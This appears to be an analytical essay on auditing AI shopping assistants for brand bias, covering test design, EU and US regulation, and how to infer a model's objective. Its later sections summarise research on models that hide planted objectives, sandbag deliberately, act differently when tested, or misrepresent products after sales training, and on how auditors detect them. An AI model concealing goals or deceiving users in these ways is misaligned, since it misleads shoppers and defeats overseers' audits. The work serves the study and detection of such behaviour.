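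In each search, two of the three models favoured the same product and the third favoured a different one. For coffee beans, backpacks and wireless earbuds, both favoured products came from the same brand, so an audit that compared only brands would have found less disagreement.

Each model was much more consistent with itself than with the others. On average, Sonnet chose its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. An auditor who tested only Sonnet could have measured its preference precisely and still been wrong about what Claude models in general recommend.

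The test has two weaknesses. The products stayed in the same order for all 900 choices, so the models may have disagreed partly because product order affects them differently. In a separate test on skincare, Haiku chose the catalogue's top result 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when the writer reversed the list. The models also ran inside Claude Code, which probably adds its own instructions, so the article may not be quite right to describe the result as the model's response without other inputs.

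A laboratory test with invented, internally consistent listings could show that a model gives weight to review counts, but it wouldn't reveal errors in a live catalogue. Shopify's catalogue, for example, listed a water bottle with 447,221 reviews, while the maker's product page showed 6,537. If the product page is right, the catalogue's count was about 68 times the real one. Haiku chose the bottle 45 times out of 50 and cited the larger number every time. Sonnet chose it 39 times, and Opus never did.

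### Which test answers which question

Researchers who use APIs can reply, largely correctly, that only an API allows controlled changes. A name-swap test needs fixed pages, but the search on ChatGPT's website may return different pages a moment later. An outsider also cannot remove the company's instructions there. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used APIs alongside the websites because APIs give researchers more control.

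API tests are also much easier to run in large numbers. The website audit collected 351 answers from ChatGPT by asking 117 questions three times each. If the correlation between repeats is 0.3, these are equivalent to 351 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 219, independent answers. That would be enough to measure a brand's 25% share to within about six percentage points, but only if all the questions concerned the same kind of product. They covered physical products in general, so the audit can't measure a preference for one coffee brand.

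But control doesn't make an API result true of the consumer product. The two kinds of test answer different questions.

| Question | Controlled API test | Test on the consumer website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the brand name alone change a product's rank? | Yes, for the model and prompt tested | Only if the auditor can control the listings |
| Does an instruction to favour a sponsor work? | Yes, for an instruction the auditor writes | No, because the auditor can't remove the company's instructions |
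| How often do users see a brand recommended? | No | Yes, for the type of user and questions tested |
| Does an update change the recommendations? | Yes, if both versions are available | Yes, with tests before and after, though other parts of the system may have changed too |

An auditor could check whether API results apply to the consumer website by pasting the same five product listings into both, with the brand names swapped in half of the trials. If an invented name lowers a coffee machine's ranking by about half a place in both, the API result probably holds for the website's model and system prompt. If the effect appears only through the API, something the company adds to the website may be suppressing it. This wouldn't test which products the assistant finds for itself, because the auditor supplies the listings.

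Website evidence should count for more than a controlled test in claims about what shoppers experience, though a controlled test is usually better for identifying causes. Some causes lie in parts of the system that neither can reach, and finding them requires information from the company.

### What the law lets outside auditors obtain

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit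 and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the new duties.

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks that its service creates. These include harm to fundamental rights, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list a high level of consumer protection among those rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover ads, and OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of them. An auditor could use the repository to see which brands have advertised, and would need this information to compare recommendations of those brands before and after a campaign.

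According to the European Commission, companies with this status must publish their risk assessments and independent auditors' reports at least once a year. These auditors check whether a company complies with the law, which is different from testing whether it favours a brand. Published reports on other services may not help much with shopping. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the 2026 reports as long, legalistic and dominated by child safety.

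Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data themselves. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, outlines both. The regulator will supervise ChatGPT alongside the Commission because OpenAI's European service is established in Ireland.

The first way covers data publicly accessible on the service. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be studying systemic risks in the EU, but they don't need a university post. This access works well for studying a social network, where posts are public, but ChatGPT writes its answers in private conversations, so it's unclear how much a shopping audit would gain.

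The second covers data that isn't public, and is open only to vetted researchers at research organisations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they may request. Several would be useful for a brand audit:

- data on recommendations, including the data used to personalise them
- data on ad targeting and advertising prices
- results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users before releasing it
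- prices, quantities and characteristics of the goods that the service offers or helps to sell

The A/B tests could be the most valuable. If OpenAI had randomly shown ads to some users and not to others, researchers could use the results to learn whether ads changed the recommendations, without having to find comparable brands that don't advertise. But researchers can obtain results only from tests the company has run.

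The regulation's examples don't include system prompts, but providers should supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as changelogs and descriptions of the system's architecture. A changelog might show whether a skew appeared with a new model or a new instruction. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask the regulator to change it. Commercial concerns may also lead to stricter security conditions.

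The process is slow compared with the pace of model updates. The regulator has 80 working days to send the request to the company or explain why it won't, and it may take longer if it gives reasons. A researcher who applied in early January 2027 might wait until late April for that decision. By then, OpenAI might have replaced the version being studied, though access to its old records would still be useful. Companies also don't always cooperate. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

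These rights have gaps. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the chat function will be designated separately. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system that OpenAI must assess anyway. If it doesn't, some of the duties might not apply to recommendations the model makes without searching. Article 40 also applies only to designated services, so it doesn't require a small travel site that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model to show researchers the assistant's instructions or the site's commissions.

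The Commission will have powers to investigate ChatGPT and its related systems. This may be the best way to get evidence that outside researchers can't, such as whether a particular instruction skewed the recommendations, but the Commission decides what to investigate.

### Rules on undisclosed promotion

EU consumer law already restricts hidden payments for prominence. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. Its definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, according to the consolidated text from the European Union (2026). The European Commission reports that a later amendment added undisclosed advertising and undisclosed paid placement in search results to the directive's list of banned practices. *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, from the Dutch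 consumer authority ACM, describes failing to disclose such payments as misleading under all circumstances.

If a booking site used the system prompt from the flight experiment and airlines paid for the prominence, hiding the payment would probably break this rule, provided the assistant's answer counts as a search result. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine supports that reading, but it was made under a different law.

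Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in a May 2023 post that people should know if an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. According to NYU's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023), the post also called for a model's output to distinguish clearly between paid and unpaid content. The post is staff guidance, not a binding rule, but the agency can act against deceptive practices under the law it enforces.

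The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover the disclosure of material connections between endorsers and advertisers, and state that online disclosures must be unavoidable to be effective. An answer that calls a coffee machine "my pick" reads much like an endorsement. If the maker had paid for that answer, a disclosure shown only after the user clicked a link might not be enough.

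Rules on paid promotion don't cover a model that favours a famous brand because of its training, since nobody has paid for the preference. The EU's amendment comes closer to covering this, because it also requires companies to disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking of search results. But a company could list price, reviews and ease of use, as OpenAI already does, without revealing how much a brand's familiarity affects the ranking.

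## What a skew shows about the model's objective

An audit can show that an assistant favours one coffee machine without showing that the model has an objective of promoting it. To draw that conclusion, an auditor needs an argument like this:

1. The assistant recommends the machine more often than the chosen baseline would predict.
2. The machine's merits don't explain the difference.
3. The text of its page, its position, the retrieved sources and the instructions in the prompt don't explain it either.
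4. The preference persists when the user words the request differently, and when it costs the user something.
5. So the model has an objective of promoting the machine.

### Where the argument can fail

Whether a model favours a product can depend on the question. When Parikh asked models to name or recommend a smartphone brand, they most often gave Samsung, but when asked next which they would pick, they most often chose Google's Pixel. An auditor who asked only Gemini, and only the last question, could mistake a preference common across models for bias towards Gemini's developer, Google.

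An auditor can rule out only the merits that the test measures as reasons for a skew. A model may have learned in training that a company's machines last longer, which would make the company's name real evidence of quality. *Incumbent Advantage* looked for signs of such knowledge in the 21 trials where a model chose a real skincare brand over an invented one with better specifications. None of the answers mentioned a feature missing from the listings, so the researchers conclude that remembered product knowledge wasn't the cause. This is weak evidence, because models often omit the real influences on a choice when they explain it, as Baig and colleagues found with hotels.

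Outsiders can't fully rule out causes inside the company's system, and even an insider who removes them one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the system prompt and a sentence on the product page both tell the assistant to recommend a machine, and either would be enough. Removing either instruction alone doesn't change the recommendation, so the insider wrongly concludes that neither caused it.

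The persistence of a skew doesn't show whether it comes from an objective or a habit. Agents in the ACES store kept their position bias when told to ignore position, and some missed a cheaper but otherwise identical product. A preference for the top left corner can therefore persist despite instructions and cost the user money, but nobody would say that the model's objective is to promote whatever appears there.

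A model could also aim to promote a brand and still pass a test of whether its recommendations leave users worse off. In *Incumbent Advantage*, real brands won every tie but rarely beat an invented brand with better specifications. That pattern fits a tie-breaker, but it also fits a model that aims both to promote the brand and to avoid bad advice. A shop assistant on commission may likewise push the house brand only when the customer loses little by it.

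*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves differently in tests, a limited number of answers may not be enough to identify its objective. For example, the model might choose impartially from an auditor's list of ten machines but promote one brand in ordinary conversations.

### Why the same choices fit several goals

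Even if the first four steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its basic problem is that many goals can explain the same choices, as Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Alignment Auditor*.

Suppose a model scores each coffee machine like this:

score = a × (made by brand A) + w × (has a five-year warranty)

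Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. If every brand A machine in the test has the warranty and no rival does, the model's choices depend only on a + w. A sum of 1 could mean that the model responds only to the brand, only to the warranty, or to both equally. Repeating the test estimates the sum more precisely but doesn't separate the two weights. To separate them, the auditor has to include brand A machines without the warranty or rivals with it.

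Bou and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the possible weights instead of a single estimate, and update it after each round of comparisons. A narrower distribution means the evidence has reduced the ambiguity. They tested the method mainly on a model trained to produce less toxic text, where they knew the true reward. In a shopping audit, the method can compare only the goals that its scoring formula can express. It also needs answers from the model as it was before the training in question, which outside auditors of ChatGPT don't have.

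A skew is also ambiguous because it depends on the model's beliefs as well as its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we normally explain an action by a belief and a desire together. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from its behaviour near an unattended plate. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. An assistant that recommends machine A may have the goal of helping the user and wrongly represent A as the best machine, or it may represent B as the best and have the goal of selling A.

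An auditor could ask the model which machine would win a laboratory test for a given user's needs, and separately ask which one that user should buy. If the model predicts that B would win but recommends A, a mistaken belief about quality is a less likely explanation for the recommendation. But the two answers conflict, and it isn't clear which one reflects the model's belief. A shopping agent that predicts B would win and then buys A is somewhat better evidence, because it has acted as well as answered.

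### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Each possible cause of a skew predicts what should happen when the auditor changes one thing.

| Explanation | Change that should remove the skew | What should remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand familiarity | Put an invented name on the same page | Preferences based on price and specifications |
| Identity cue | Remove the line that tells the model who made it | Preferences that other companies' models share |
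| Operator instruction | Delete the instruction | The model's preferences under a neutral prompt |
| Inserted text | Restore a clean copy of the page | Effects of the name, the position and the true facts |
| Position | List each product equally often in every position | Any preference for the product itself |
| Trained objective | None of the above, unless the change hides which product is which | The skew, including in new forms such as leaving out a rival's discount |

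The meaningless strings that Kumar and Lakkaraju tested are the clearest case of inserted text causing a skew. Llama 2 almost never mentioned the $199 coffee machine without the string inserted for it, so the model had no general objective of selling that machine. Likewise, the sponsored recommendations in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment followed an operator's instruction, so they weren't evidence of a trained preference for those airlines.

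If replacing a brand name with an invented one removes the skew, the cause could have been either the name's familiarity or an objective of promoting the product, because a model with that objective could no longer recognize the product. The auditor could then identify the maker indirectly, for example by describing the product as coming from "the company that trained you". If the skew returns, the name alone didn't cause it, though the company's reputation might have. To test for an effect of reputation, the auditor could use an equally famous company, described just as indirectly, as a control.

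An objective is also a poor explanation if the only argument for it is that the other five explanations have failed. The auditor should test what an objective predicts outside recommendations, such as whether the model's summaries of reviews favour brand A.

### A crossed test of name and text

An auditor can separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its page by swapping the page text between brands. The figures in the following example are invented.

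Two coffee machines have the same price, rating and specifications. Brand A starts with text 1 and brand B with text 2. The auditor runs 100 trials, swaps the texts, and runs another 100. In each set, A appears first in 50 trials and second in the other 50.

| Version | A wins | B wins | Log-odds for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with text 1, B with text 2 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| A with text 2, B with text 1 | 45 | 55 | −0.20 |

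The log-odds are ln(A's wins / B's wins), which is zero when the brands are level. The name effect, n, is the same in both versions. The text effect, t, helps whichever brand has text 1:

n + t = 0.85

n − t = −0.20

Adding the equations gives 2n, and subtracting them gives 2t. Before rounding, n is 0.32 and t is 0.52. If both machines had equally good texts, the name alone would give A this share:

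exp(0.32) / [1 + exp(0.32)] ≈ 58%

The text alone would give its brand about 63%. An auditor who ran only the original pairing might have attributed A's whole 20-point lead over an even split to the brand, but the name alone adds about eight points.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 trials per version, the confidence interval for the name effect runs from 0.03 to 0.61 in log-odds, or from 51% to 65% of choices. If position strongly affects the model's choices, combining the two orders makes the name and position effects look smaller than they are, so the auditor should calculate the log-odds for each order separately and average them.

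The calculation assumes that the name and the text don't interact, so text 1 helps A and B equally. The auditor can't test this assumption with only two versions, because two results always fit two unknowns exactly. Testing it takes two more versions in which both machines have the same text. If there is no interaction, A should win about 58% of the time in each.

Suppose A instead wins 70% when both pages use text 1 and 45% when both use text 2. Comparing these results with the table shows that B does equally well with either text, so text 1 helps only A. Perhaps text 1 refers to long experience, which is more convincing from an old company. The name effect of 0.32 is now the average of 0.85 with text 1 and −0.20 with text 2, so it isn't accurate for either. The auditor should report the name effect for each text separately, and test many more texts before making a claim about product pages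 in general.

The ranking experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* found such an interaction between brand and quality. It explained 1.9% of the variance in rank, more than the 1.2% that brand explained by itself. *The Popular Get More Popular* suggests a penalty for mismatched names and pages, which would be another example.

The method also fails when one brand wins every trial, as the real skincare brands did, because the log-odds are then infinite. The auditor would instead need a price-based measure like the one Buecheler and colleagues use.

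### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a preference that follows whatever identity the model is given, as GPT-4o's did when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was Gemini. When the researchers told models they were not ChatGPT, the preference for the rival often grew stronger, so merely mentioning a name doesn't cause a preference for it.

The experiments covered word pairings and ratings, and an association between "me" and "good" explains those results more simply than an objective does. If the skew does reflect an objective, it might be to favour whatever the model is told it is, but it isn't to promote OpenAI.

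Parikh's results also fit a model's narrow preference for itself. When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. The developer bias, by the formula used earlier, is 77 percentage points. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. A model whose objective was to promote its developer's products should have favoured those too.

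Training can also produce a preference that nobody intended, such as the shift towards specialist brands that Parikh traced to training data with almost no brands in it. Part of that preference was present before Tulu, one of the open models, had learned to answer questions. At that stage, Tulu completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20.

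The developer didn't intend this preference, but it could still reflect an objective, because the term describes what the model's choices serve. The preference is unusually general, affecting browsers, shoes and even sauces, but the brands it favors include Firefox, Aldi and Hermès, which share no commercial interest. Parikh's word "taste" fits better than "objective", at least until someone shows that models follow this preference at the user's expense. An auditor who tested only running shoes could have mistaken it for a commercial preference for Brooks, so it's worth testing unrelated kinds of product before drawing a conclusion about one brand.

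The last case is a developer that trains a model for sales without disclosing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers and chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also on the customers' comments.

After training, Llama 3.1 8B won about 56% of contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the first method and 2.60% with the second, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen3 8B barely gained any sales, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27%, respectively. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract come from different training methods,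 and the 14.0% is a rise of only 0.3 percentage points.

The developer in such a case has an objective, but the model may have learned only which phrases were rewarded in training. An auditor could ask the trained model whether a customer with a working coffee machine needs another one. If the model recommended a purchase there too, and in other situations unlike its training, that would be some evidence that it also has an objective.

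El and Zou's models wrote sales pitches and didn't choose products, but a developer could train a shopping assistant in a similar way by rewarding completed purchases. Deleting the system prompt wouldn't remove the resulting skew. A name-swap test would probably miss it, because the assistant would favour whatever people are likely to buy, whoever makes it. An auditor would have to check how often the assistant recommends buying a cheaper product or nothing at all.

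### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by training an objective into a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Teams that didn't know the objective then examined the model.

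*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Like that team, outside auditors of a commercial shopping assistant don't have the model's training data.

A single failure doesn't show that auditors could never have found the objective from the model's answers alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise with models trained to underperform deliberately, and warns that one auditing team and ten models are too few to measure a detection rate. Some of its promising methods also came only after the exercise had ended and the auditors knew which models had been trained to underperform.

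Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many pieces of unfinished text for the model to continue. That tool uses only the model's outputs, but a consumer chat window doesn't offer it. Tools that read the model's internal activations were less effective.

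None of the 14 behaviours is a preference for another company's brand. The closest is self-promotion, in which the model summarises information in ways that make the model look good. The investigator reliably found this through ordinary chat, but it rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An assistant that favours a brand for every user should therefore be much easier to catch than one that does so only for users who seem unlikely to compare prices.

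In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a commercial preference for the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model. They prompted one copy of the model to prefer Fanta, then trained a second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated text. They chose a stage of training at which the second copy often named Fanta when asked about drinks but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

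Two AI auditors examined this model in 30 sessions each. They had instructions to look for hidden preferences, but didn't know the topic. One, called Petri, found the preference in 33% of its sessions, and the other, the AuditBench investigator, in 17%. With five independent sessions, Petri would have this chance of finding it at least once:

1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 86%

But the other sessions could produce false leads, and the auditor wouldn't know which report to believe.

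The researchers then attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copied the most consistent one, the preference for Fanta, and lost much of what had kept Fanta out of other conversations. Petri now found the preference in every session, and the other auditor found it in 67%.

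This method requires the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities, which outside auditors of consumer assistants usually lack. It may also work best against preferences planted in a similar way. With a Qwen model, Petri's success rate rose only from 8% to 47%.

Unlike the AI auditors, shopping auditors already know which products to ask about. Someone who asked this model many questions about soft drinks would probably notice how often it named Fanta. But that would show only that the model had a preference. It had learned to name a favourite drink, and the study didn't test whether it would mislead users in order to sell them one.

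Auditors could get further if a developer let them train a copy of the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of each model to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less change. They calculate:

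recovery = (behaviour score with limited training) / (behaviour score with full training)

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable parameters, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that a large search had never found in the model. In other tests, the method distinguished models with planted behaviours, such as flattery and laziness, from matched controls when ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't. None of these behaviours was commercial, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. In a brand audit, a model might also learn to promote a famous brand faster simply because the name appeared more often in its training data, so the auditor would need an equally famous brand as a control.

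Searching individual answers for hidden promotion is also difficult because such answers may be rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as detectors of ten kinds of manipulation, including commercial manipulation. They used prompts to produce manipulation that was easy to see. When told which kind to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, on average.

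If 100 answers out of 10,000 contain hidden promotion, a detector with those rates flags 88 of them and 990 clean ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

88 / (88 + 990) ≈ 8%

The newer GPT-5.4 did no better, catching 82% and wrongly flagging 11%. An auditor can avoid judging individual answers by comparing how often the detector flags two versions of an assistant, such as one with a suspect instruction and one without. But with GPT-4.1's error rates, an instruction that adds hidden promotion to 1% of answers raises the flag rate only from 10% to 10.8%. The auditor would need about 24,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
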